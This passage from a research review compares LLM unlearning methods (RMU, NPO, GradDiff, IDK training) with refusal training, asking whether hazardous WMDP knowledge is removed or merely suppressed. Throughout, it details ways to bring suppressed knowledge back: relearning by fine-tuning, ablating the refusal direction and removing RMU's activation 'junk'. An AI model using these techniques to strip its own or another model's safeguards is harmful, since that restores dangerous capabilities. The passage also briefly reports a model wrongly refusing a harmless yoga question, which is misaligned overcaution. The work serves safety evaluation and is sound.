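| logit lens, best layer | 30.0% (15%) | 29.6% (none) | 39.2% (63%) |

The NPO figure for removing directions comes from a single layer, because removing them at every layer also reduced the model to guessing on MMLU. RMU is again easy to undo except with the logit lens. After fine-tuning, the NPO and refusal-trained models recovered to exactly the same accuracy, and pruning had almost no effect on either. These results don't support the idea that NPO removes knowledge more thoroughly than refusal training, but with such small gaps they can't show that the two methods are equally robust.

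### Later studies with a refusal baseline

Some newer papers include a refusal-trained model but don't measure recovered knowledge. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) measures how often harmful requests succeed, which doesn't show how much knowledge remains in the model's weights. Refusal training with DPO typically reduced the success rate to between 5% and 10%. An unlearning baseline trained on a list of harmful examples reduced it to almost zero for harmful questions asked without a jailbreak. Against jailbreaks, that baseline was much less effective than the paper's own method, which makes the model forget everything outside a chosen field.

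In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) test refusal training alongside gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on WMDP. They trained every comparison method both on the original texts and on questions and reported whichever worked better, which reduces the effect of unequal training data on the comparison. Their own method instructs one model to act as if it had unlearned a topic, then trains a second model to give similar replies without the instruction. They call this unlearning although it aims for a clear refusal, so refusal training and unlearning overlap even in the design of new methods.

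The closest follow-up is *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which compares twelve methods, including RMU, NPO, DPO with a refusal, and IDK+AP, on WMDP biology using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The refusal-type methods lowered forced-choice accuracy less than the others did, unlike in Łucki and colleagues' study, where DPO had the lowest score of all. But the follow-up's DPO model followed instructions and solved arithmetic problems about as well as the original model. IDK+AP did much more damage than DPO, the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found when they used both to make a model forget larger numbers of TOFU authors.

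After fine-tuning on samples from the forget set, NPO and its relatives generally kept more of their effect than RMU or DPO. This agrees with Łucki and colleagues and again groups RMU, an unlearning method, with refusal training. After fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to biology, however, NPO was less robust than RMU. DPO was the most robust refusal-type method on this test, but it was not consistently the most robust after fine-tuning on the forget set.

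A repeat of the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, included RMU and NPO but no refusal baseline. The unrelated tasks were arithmetic problems (GSM8K), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST2).

| WMDP accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B after | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| unlearning only | 32% | 36% |
| fine-tuning on GSM8K | 32% | 60% |
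| fine-tuning on MNLI | 35% | 70% |
| fine-tuning on SST2 | 36% | 53% |
| fine-tuning on forget-set samples | 79% | 69% |

Training on MNLI, a dataset of sentence comparisons, nearly doubled the NPO model's accuracy on hazardous biology. MNLI doesn't teach virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. This is stronger evidence against deep unlearning than anything in the original study, because the retain set there was about biology. The NPO model had also lost the ability to solve any GSM8K problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. Almost any ordinary training may repair some of that damage and bring back the suppressed knowledge with it.

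Training on ten samples of general biology undid RMU in Zephyr-7B, but training on three unrelated tasks hardly affected it in Qwen2.5-14B. The choice of data could explain the difference. Łucki and colleagues found that their RMU model broke down even when asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, so harmless biology texts can set off the disturbance, and training on them would push the model to stop producing it. Unrelated text such as film reviews presumably never sets it off, so training on that text would leave it in place. The two studies also used different models and different amounts of data, and neither tested this explanation.

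NPO's lead also disappears in a test of free writing. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that forcing particular hazardous text out of Zephyr-7B was harder after RMU than after NPO. NPO also tended to lower performance on WMDP's chemistry material, which was in none of the forget sets, while RMU left it about the same. Either unlearning method can therefore look more thorough, depending on whether the test uses related data, unrelated data or free writing, and a refusal baseline run on only one of these could look better than either method.

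## Is the information still in the weights?

All three models that Łucki and colleagues compared regained hazardous knowledge after a little fine-tuning. But the models may have learned some of the answers from the forget-set samples used for fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem by fine-tuning on facts that provide no information about the facts being tested.

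### How the test works

One of their datasets pairs events of the twentieth century with years. Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. Learning the first date brings nobody closer to knowing the second. The test uses hundreds of such facts and has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
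2. Divide them at random into a large set T, for training, and a small set V, for validation.
3. Apply an unlearning method to T and V together.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

If unlearning has removed the facts in V, the model can only guess at them, however well it learns T. If unlearning has only suppressed them, retraining on T rewards the model for answering this kind of question again, and the change should carry over to V because the same unlearning suppressed both sets. A high score on V therefore shows that the weights still held those facts, so unlearning had not removed them under Deeb and Roger's mutual-information definition.

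They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (V accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (V accuracy of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model also gets the retraining, so practice with the question format should not count as recovered knowledge. The recovery rate differs from the recovered share used for Łucki and colleagues' results, which counts only the accuracy lost in unlearning. Suppose a model scores 60% originally, 30% after unlearning and 54% after retraining, and that retraining doesn't change the original's score. The recovery rate is 54/60, or 90%, while the recovered share is 24/30, or 80%. A model that had lost all the knowledge and recovered none of it would still score about 25% by guessing on four-option questions, which gives a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. Recovery rates therefore make unlearning look less effective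 than recovered shares do.

### What Deeb and Roger tested

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | When the model learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Years | historical events and their dates | pretraining |
| MMLU | exam questions, with T and V from different groups of subjects | pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | a filtered selection of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions | pretraining |
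| Random Birthdays | invented people with random years of birth | fine-tuning, just before unlearning |

The ordinary WMDP questions are not independent, since some test the same fact and others require the same skill. Deeb and Roger filtered them strictly, keeping only 785 of 3,260, and they say most of the questions they dropped probably would not have compromised the test. They divided each dataset into five splits of 157 questions, used four as T and one as V, and ran the test twice with different choices of V.

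Deeb and Roger compared GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. This last method fine-tunes the model on a statement of each incorrect option for every question, to try to make it unable to tell which option is true. All three methods used plain sentences, whereas the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

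For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The sampling error on each accuracy is at most about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion. Running the same test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, which Łucki and colleagues also studied, again recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the information survived only because the methods had to be gentle enough to preserve the retain set. They strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining on T still recovered a large part of the accuracy on V, which shows that the dates were still in the weights.

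### Two controls

These results mean little if T teaches V. To check, Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on T. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above 25%, but some excess is expected from the best of several training runs.

This control covers only the birthdays. Llama had learned the other three datasets in pretraining, so no copy without that knowledge was available, and the test relies on careful selection of the questions for those datasets. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a possible leak in the cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. A model could learn from T that long answers tend to be right and then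 do better on V without knowing any more about cybersecurity. This may inflate the recovery on WMDP somewhat, but it can hardly explain the recovery on Years, where every option is a year.

The other control checks whether the test detects suppression when it is certainly there. Deeb and Roger built a model that hides facts by design:

1. They fine-tuned the first half of the layers on invented birthdays, with the second half frozen, until accuracy reached 98%.
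2. They then froze the first half, so the facts had to stay where they were, and used GradDiff on the second half to make the model forget some of the birthdays.
3. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays. The model therefore had to hide particular people's birthdays and could not simply stop answering questions about birthdays in general.

Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was trained to hide and stayed at 82% on the others. After retraining on T, accuracy on the hidden birthdays quickly returned to 83%, about the same as on birthdays the model was never trained to hide. Deeb and Roger needed many attempts to get the model to hide the facts, but not to recover them.

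The control model without the facts reaches about 31% accuracy, and the control model known to suppress them reaches 83%, which is 85% of its accuracy before any unlearning. The methods applied to pretrained facts had recovery rates of 88% or more, so their results look much like those of the model that suppresses the facts.

### The exception for newly learned facts

On the ordinary birthdays dataset, where every layer could change, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. Since the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a 35% recovery rate corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 34%, barely above the 31.2% of the model that had never seen them. By this test, these two methods had removed most of the facts.

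The control model makes this result more convincing because it shows that retraining on T can bring back invented birthdays that are hidden in the weights. It isn't conclusive, because the control's facts had to be hidden in one half of the network. GradDiff with every layer trainable might have hidden the birthdays in a way that retraining doesn't undo, but removal is the simpler explanation.

Deeb and Roger discovered the exception by correcting a mistake in their dataset. An earlier version gave some names to more than one person, with different birthdays, and retraining on T recovered the facts after all three methods. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicate names after a reviewer asked about them. With the new names, most of the information no longer came back after GradDiff or training on wrong answers.

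They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so more fine-tuning can easily reverse it. That would fit the difference between the methods, since GradDiff pushes the weights away from what the model has just learned, while RMU scrambles activations and has no particular tendency to undo the earlier training. But they tested only one dataset of this kind and left the general question open.

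Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge more directly, in models that process images and text. They matched real faces with synthetic ones and real landmarks with fictitious ones, fine-tuned the models on the invented half, and then applied NPO to each half with identical settings. Performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. They measured how fast the models stopped answering, not whether the knowledge could return, so the experiment supports only part of Deeb and Roger's explanation.

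They also give a theoretical reason for the difference. If a model has learned something by fine-tuning, there is always a set of weights that lacks this knowledge and has lost nothing else, namely the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge no such earlier version exists. Let γ be how far the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall. Under Chew and colleagues' assumptions, the loss on other knowledge is then at least

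μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants and the whole expression is positive. A bound of this form follows if lowering the target score by γ means moving the weights a distance of at least γ/K, and if moving them a distance d costs at least μd²/2 − ε₀d elsewhere. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which says in effect that the model has no large change available that leaves its other knowledge intact. Whether real networks are like that is an empirical question.

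### A repeat with mixed results

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on more methods, including NPO, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. These are Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracies on V after unlearning with each method, and then after retraining on T. The recovered shares in brackets are calculated using the accuracies before unlearning, which were 99.3% on the birthdays and 65.6% on WMDP-Deduped.

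| Method | Birthdays | WMDP-Deduped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 23.5% → 87.2% (84%) | 29.2% → 66.8% (103%) |
| GradDiff | 64.9% → 80.2% (44%) | 30.5% → 62.4% (91%) |
| RMU | 36.3% → 88.5% (83%) | 29.9% → 64.9% (98%) |
| Training on wrong answers | 61.7% → 73.8% (32%) | 26.2% → 52.2% (66%) |
| NPO | 71.3% → 78.3% (25%) | 35.6% → 58.4% (76%) |

The results in the WMDP column agree with Deeb and Roger's. Less of the lost accuracy comes back after NPO than after RMU, as in Łucki and colleagues' biology experiments, but three quarters of the accuracy lost to NPO still returns.

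The birthdays column is harder to interpret. GradDiff, NPO and training on wrong answers have lower recovered shares there than on WMDP, and RMU has a high share, which fits the exception. But the three methods with low shares had not unlearned much before retraining, since the models still answered more than 60% of the questions correctly. GradDiff's final accuracy of 80.2% would count as a recovery rate of about 81%, although less than half of the lost accuracy came back. Gradient ascent, which also pushes against the earlier training, lowered accuracy to the level of guessing, but retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

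On Zephyr-7B, Guo and colleagues found recovered shares of only about 15% to 22% on the birthdays for GradDiff, RMU, NPO and training on wrong answers. Newly learned facts therefore often seem easier to remove than pretrained ones, but the outcome varies with the model, the method and probably the training settings. A method can't be assumed to have removed a fact just because the model learned it recently.

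### What this means for TOFU

Models learn every fact about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images, also criticizes TOFU for this, along with the text benchmark MUSE and MLLMU-Bench, which Chen and colleagues used. For this reason, Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge. They say their own birthdays results overestimate how robust some methods are.

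This problem especially affects comparisons with refusal training. GradDiff and NPO may be able to reverse the recent fine-tuning that taught the model about TOFU's fictional authors, whereas IDK training adds a new reply and leaves the old answer largely intact. TOFU could therefore show a real difference between unlearning and refusal that disappears when the knowledge comes from pretraining. If so, NPO's good forget quality on TOFU is weak evidence that it can remove virology knowledge from a model trained on thousands of documents about it.

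Deeb and Roger's test wouldn't be straightforward on TOFU either, because TOFU's fictional authors are not independent in the required sense. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on some of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors rose considerably. Phi-1.5 had no earlier knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. TOFU thus fails the check that the birthdays passed, and an improvement on V would not prove that the model had kept the facts.

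### Can any method pass?

Sondej and Yang blame the high recovery rates partly on the damage that Deeb and Roger allowed. In 50 unlearning runs, the forgetting achieved before the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, while forgetting achieved later usually did not. They describe Deeb and Roger's limit as a 5% rise in the same loss, but it was a limit on accuracy, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. A stricter limit would not have made the usual methods effective. When Sondej and Yang allowed their comparison methods, including GradDiff, only 0.1% damage to general performance, none lowered accuracy by more than one point.

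Their explanation is that ordinary unlearning mostly damages concepts that many facts share. In a small Llama model, an update to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on T repairs the shared concepts, and the facts in V return with them. Before each update, their method, CIR, filters out the parts of the model's activations and gradients that are common to many texts, so the update acts mainly on what is specific to one fact.

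Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, combined CIR with a similar filter of their own, called MCU, which acts on the unlearning loss. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B with further filtered WMDP questions:

| Accuracy on V | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU, before → after retraining on T | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
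| CIR, before → after | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| CIR with MCU, before → after | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With both filters, accuracy stayed close to guessing on all three datasets, and the models' MMLU scores fell by less than 1.5 points. So a method can pass the test on pretrained facts without badly damaging the model. This is also evidence against the worry that retraining on T would restore knowledge regardless of what the unlearning method had done.

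Passing is still not proof of removal, since facts hidden separately could escape the test, and Xiao and colleagues' theory gives a concrete reason to take that possibility seriously. They estimate that retraining reverses the following fraction of the change that unlearning made along one direction of the activations:

1 − exp(−cσ²n)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. MCU deliberately puts its changes into low-variance directions. On this formula alone, retraining would reverse those changes too, after a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that the signals along these directions would in practice cancel out, so that even unlimited retraining could not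 reliably reverse the changes. That would make the facts very hard to recover by fine-tuning, but another kind of attack might still recover them. Their main results cover only retraining, and they leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Closer to refusal or to removal?

Roger based his claim that current techniques are closer to refusal training than to removal on one observation in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*: no technique came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any of the four datasets. After the birthdays dataset was corrected, this was no longer true of GradDiff and training on wrong answers on that dataset. CIR with MCU has since done better on pretrained facts as well. The part of his claim about removal still holds up well for the methods that most papers use and the knowledge that matters for safety.

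The part of the claim about refusal training has less evidence. Deeb and Roger's main experiments include no model trained to refuse or to say "I don't know", and neither do the experiments of Guo and colleagues, Sondej and Yang, or Xiao and colleagues. Training on wrong answers comes closest because it also teaches a replacement reply, but unlike refusal training, it targets the fact itself. Roger seems to have assumed that a refusal-trained model would recover nearly everything.

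That is a reasonable guess, since fine-tuning restored all the lost accuracy in Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model, and the model built to hide birthdays behaved as one would expect a refusing model to. But the size of the gap matters. If a refusal-trained Llama had a recovery rate of 99% on Years and GradDiff had one of 88%, GradDiff might have removed a modest amount that refusal training leaves in place. If both had a rate of 88%, the missing 12% would more likely reflect general damage from being trained twice, and no evidence would remain that GradDiff removes anything.

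A commenter on Roger's post raised the opposite objection, that the test may be too strict. Suppose someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model with "some magical scalpel". The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, so the model could fill in the rest if given a few facts about the books. Roger replied that such a model wouldn't be safe, since an attacker could also use the hole to recover what was cut. He is right about the definition of removal, because a hole that lets someone reconstruct the facts still carries information about them.

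The test doesn't suit general skills such as programming, but Roger thinks developers could remove many of those too. He points out in his post that skills depend on facts. For example, nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax, and a developer could try to remove that knowledge. For hazardous biology, developers would have to find facts that a dangerous skill depends on and that a capable model could not work out again.

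## Is the knowledge hidden by the same mechanism?

Even if an unlearned model still has the knowledge in its weights, the mechanism that keeps it from using that knowledge could differ from the one in a refusal-trained model. One way to test this is to find what produces refusals inside a model, turn it off, and see whether an unlearned model answers correctly again.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, Llama-3-8B represents every token by a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. This list can be treated as an arrow in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal does too. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions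 from the average on harmful ones. This gave a candidate direction for every layer, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1, and a the activations for a token. Removing the direction means replacing a with

a′ = a − (a·r) r

The product a·r measures how far the activations extend along r. The formula subtracts that part and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

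The models could answer the harmful requests once the refusal direction was removed, so their safety training had left the knowledge in place. This suggests a test for unlearning. If a method hides knowledge behind ordinary refusal, removing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back.

The test may miss some kinds of refusal, though. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, or wrongly declines. Some prompts were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused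 roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed every kind of refusal.

IDK training teaches a model to say it doesn't know, which is closer to declining an unanswerable question than to refusing a harmful one. Removing a direction computed from harmful requests might therefore leave an IDK-trained model's behaviour mostly intact.

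### What RMU adds to the activations

An informal analysis from 2024 examined how RMU's fixed random target changes activations in the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues released. On hazardous prompts, the activations suddenly become much larger at the layer RMU targets, and their direction differs greatly from the original model's from that layer onward. The analysis describes the component RMU adds to the activations as "junk".

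*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a blog post based on an undergraduate thesis, estimates the junk direction by averaging the difference between the two models' activations on the same hazardous prompts. It reports that removing this direction let the RMU model write coherent text about hazardous topics again and regain about 71% of its lost accuracy on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity.

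Removing the junk did not restore all of the knowledge. This led to the suggestion that RMU not only adds junk, which is a shallow mechanism, but also makes some of the knowledge inaccessible at a deeper level. The coherent answers also sometimes differed from the original model's. One said that no example was known, although the original model had readily named one. A possible reason is that RMU changes what certain neurons write into the activations but not what they respond to. Neurons that used to contribute knowledge on hazardous text would now write junk instead, and removing the junk would not restore their old contribution. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

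Łucki and colleagues cancelled the difference at every layer of the same model and recovered all the lost accuracy, which makes the deeper component look doubtful, at least for biology. The 29% may be missing mostly because a single direction is an imprecise description of what RMU does.

On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, duahaulaplanh recovered 74.2% of the lost accuracy in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity by removing the same single direction for both topics. Removing a random direction recovered almost nothing, so the recovery depended on which direction was removed.

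The post then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to see which features made up the direction. In the original Gemma model, the largest contributors concerned generic subjects such as programming and statistics. After RMU, they included words related to infectious diseases and medical imaging terms. The model therefore seems to use knowledge of the topic to recognise when to produce the junk. So RMU probably did not remove everything about the topic, although recognising that a text is about infection takes far less knowledge than answering a WMDP question. This is also a single result from one small model.

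### Does removing refusal restore an unlearned model?

The junk direction is found by comparing two models on the same prompts, and the refusal direction by comparing two kinds of prompt in the same model. Removing the junk direction undoes whatever consistent change a method made, so if the knowledge returns, we learn that it survived but not whether refusal was hiding it. Removing the refusal direction tests whether refusal was hiding it.

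A small single-author project from 2026 tried both on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to unlearn WMDP biology with a different method. Four of the methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff and IDK+AP, the variant of IDK training that also discourages refusals on the retain set. The other two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a penalty during unlearning that is meant to keep later training on unrelated tasks from undoing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed this penalty, ILU, in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. The project had only one model per method, so its results can't separate the effect of a method from the quirks of one training run.

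The refusal test was valid for only one of the six models. In the ILU-RMU model, removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, so the direction clearly controlled refusal. WMDP accuracy didn't rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In the RMU model, the direction controlled refusals only partly. The GradDiff, NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote text too broken to measure their refusals properly.

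The test could not be run on the IDK+AP model, the only one of the six that had been trained to decline, because it had no refusals of harmful requests to remove. Its refusal rate was 0%, compared with 98% for the original Llama. The AP term may have caused this as a side effect, by weakening refusals in general.

There is a geometric reason to expect the null result for ILU-RMU, which uses RMU's random target. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, show that in a space of many dimensions a random vector is almost certainly close to a right angle with any given concept direction. For a random vector u and a concept direction v, both of length 1, and d dimensions, the probability that their cosine similarity lies between −ε and ε is at least

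1 − 2 exp( −(d − 1)ε²/2 )

With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is 98.8%. If the similarity is 0.05, removing v reduces the squared length of u by only 0.25%. Removing the refusal direction would therefore leave nearly all of RMU's random target in place.

The null result is also narrower than it seems, because the project measured forced-choice accuracy. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two ordinary chat models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B refused many of the open questions but almost never refused to pick a letter. It chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

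They also measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction. It was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused, but below 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, which cut the probability of refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Removing the refusal direction hardly affected which letter the model chose. The second model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern in its activations only weakly.

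Refusal is thus nearly inactive when a chat model has to choose a letter, so removing it can restore little there. The ILU-RMU result is still good evidence that ordinary refusal did not cause the low WMDP score. It doesn't show whether the same model would also refuse the questions if they were open-ended. Testing that would require grading its written answers with the refusal direction removed.

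### Two other ways to bring the knowledge back

The project's second test removed a forget-topic direction, computed the same way as the junk direction. The third test fine-tuned each model on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The original Llama scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The bracketed figures in the table are recovered shares. The accuracies before the two tests differed by at most 0.3 points.

| Model | WMDP biology after unlearning | After removing the topic direction | After fine-tuning on GSM8K | MMLU before → after GSM8K |
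|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% (57%) | 69.5% (92%) | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.9% (61%) | 57.8% (61%) | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% (64%) | 49.3% (48%) | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | 44.3% (37%) | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | 54.1% (59%) | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 42.1% (19%) | 40.4% (14%) | 47.3% → 41.1% |

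The RMU result is the clearest. WMDP accuracy rose by 41 points after training on arithmetic, which can't teach a model virology. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, so a general improvement does not explain the gain. A general improvement might explain GradDiff's gain, since that model started at chance on MMLU and gained about 30 points on both benchmarks. NPO and NPO-ILU are hard to interpret because both models wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

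The ILU models may have had an advantage in the third test, which used GSM8K for fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues include GSM8K in the ILU penalty by default. In their own experiments on Zephyr-7B, however, the protection extended to tasks that the penalty had not included.

Those experiments also confirm that fine-tuning on arithmetic undoes RMU. Before fine-tuning, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B scored 32% on WMDP biology. During fine-tuning on GSM8K, its score averaged 59% over three points, close to the original model's 64%. NPO lost less of its effect, with the score rising from 48% to 53%. Fine-tuning on five other unrelated tasks, including film review classification, undid RMU about as thoroughly as arithmetic.

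This conflicts with the Qwen2.5-14B results in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, where training on arithmetic or film reviews had little effect on RMU. RMU's failure to survive in Zephyr and Llama also counts against a general explanation that it survives unrelated training because unrelated text never triggers its disturbance. The results may differ because of the base model or the amount of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained until performance on the new task stopped improving.

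### Why was the IDK+AP model harder to restore?

Removing the topic direction recovered 19% of the accuracy lost under IDK+AP, compared with 57% under RMU, and fine-tuning on arithmetic recovered only 14%, compared with 92%. This is surprising because the IDK+AP loss never directly penalises the true answer, so the method seems the most likely of the six to leave the knowledge easy to recover.

This order is less surprising given the results of Łucki and colleagues, who also found RMU easier to undo than refusal training on most tests. RMU makes a uniform shift, while learning to say "I don't know" can involve many small changes spread over the layers, and an average difference might capture only some of them. But the refusal-trained model that Łucki and colleagues tested still recovered 62% when they removed activation directions, far more than the 19% here.

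A competing explanation is general damage to the model, which a recovery test aimed at biology can't repair. The IDK+AP model scored 47.3% on MMLU, compared with 62.5% for the RMU model. Arithmetic training lowered the IDK+AP model's score further, to 41.1%.

We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by treating the RMU model's 62.5% on MMLU as the score of an undamaged model. After the arithmetic training, the IDK+AP model had kept 43% of that model's advantage over guessing. If the damage had affected biology to the same extent, the model would have scored about 46% on WMDP with nothing suppressed, but it scored 40.4%. Before the arithmetic training, the same reasoning gives an expected score of about 54%, and the model scored 35.2%. The gap that damage does not explain therefore shrank from about 19 points to about 5. On this reading, the training lifted much of the suppression,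 but further damage concealed the change.

The calculation assumes that the damage was spread evenly, which nobody has checked. MMLU accuracy might also have fallen because the "I don't know" response had spread to other subjects. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, instructing a model to refuse lowered its forced-choice accuracy by about 20 points without changing any weights. Some of the apparent damage in the IDK+AP model could therefore be further suppression that arithmetic problems did not remove.

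The choice of training data may matter too. GSM8K has no biology questions, so training on it may not undo an IDK-trained model's habit of answering "I don't know" to them. Łucki and colleagues trained a refusal-trained model on ten samples of harmless biology, and it regained 80% of its lost accuracy. Running the same test on the IDK+AP model, along with a check on MMLU, would be more informative than training on arithmetic alone.

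So the low recovery figures don't show that IDK+AP removed more knowledge than RMU. They also don't support the usual assumption that a model trained to decline is always the easiest to restore. A badly damaged refusal baseline will recover little, and any unlearning method compared with it will look shallow.

### Are the restored answers based on knowledge?

A model can pick the right multiple-choice answer without being able to explain why it is right. To check for this, the project graded the text that the RMU and ILU-RMU models wrote on questions where removing the topic direction changed their answer from wrong to right. It also graded their text on questions they had answered correctly all along.

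| Answers graded | Sound reasoning | Right letter, but no support in the text | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, restored | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, restored | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the restored answers came with sound reasoning, so the rise in forced-choice accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge returned. The baseline is itself only 60% to 63%, the share of sound reasoning among answers these models had right all along. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of its answers, so unlearning had damaged the models' explanations, and removing the direction did not repair that damage.

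Lucky guesses account for some of the rest. If the restored RMU model knows some answers and guesses the others, a score of 53.9% means it knows about 39% and guesses another 15% correctly. More than a quarter of its right answers would then be luck, and we could not expect sound reasoning for those.

The samples were small. The percentages are all consistent with groups of about 30 answers, so even the difference between 40% and 63% could be due to chance. A smaller grading after the arithmetic training showed a similar pattern, but it wasn't blind. The results are a good reason to grade written answers in recovery tests, but they don't reliably show how much to discount forced-choice scores.

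### Replacing the noise with a refusal

If RMU's random vector is unrelated to refusal, a developer could replace it with the refusal direction. Dang and colleagues did this with a method similar to RMU. It trains the model so that its activations on forget-set text move towards the original activations plus a multiple of a chosen vector. Like RMU, it applies the same retain loss to Wikipedia text. They then measured how often the model refused harmless instructions unrelated to the forget set.

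| Llama-3-8B | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Refusals of harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| trained towards a random vector | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| trained towards the refusal direction | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The two trained models score almost the same on both benchmarks, but one responds normally to harmless requests while the other refuses all of them. On Zephyr-7B, the refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 8.6% to 37.5%, while the random vector raised them only to 9.6%. The Wikipedia text may have been a poor safeguard because it contains no instructions, so the retain loss did not train the model to keep following them.

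Dang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training Llama-3-8B to drop the refusal component from its activations on forget-set text. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, and WMDP accuracy fell from 58.7% to 38.4%. MMLU accuracy also dropped by almost nine points, so part of the WMDP decline is general damage. Even so, we can't tell from a low WMDP score whether refusal is involved, because low scores occurred both in a model that refused every harmless request and in this one, which refused very few harmful requests.

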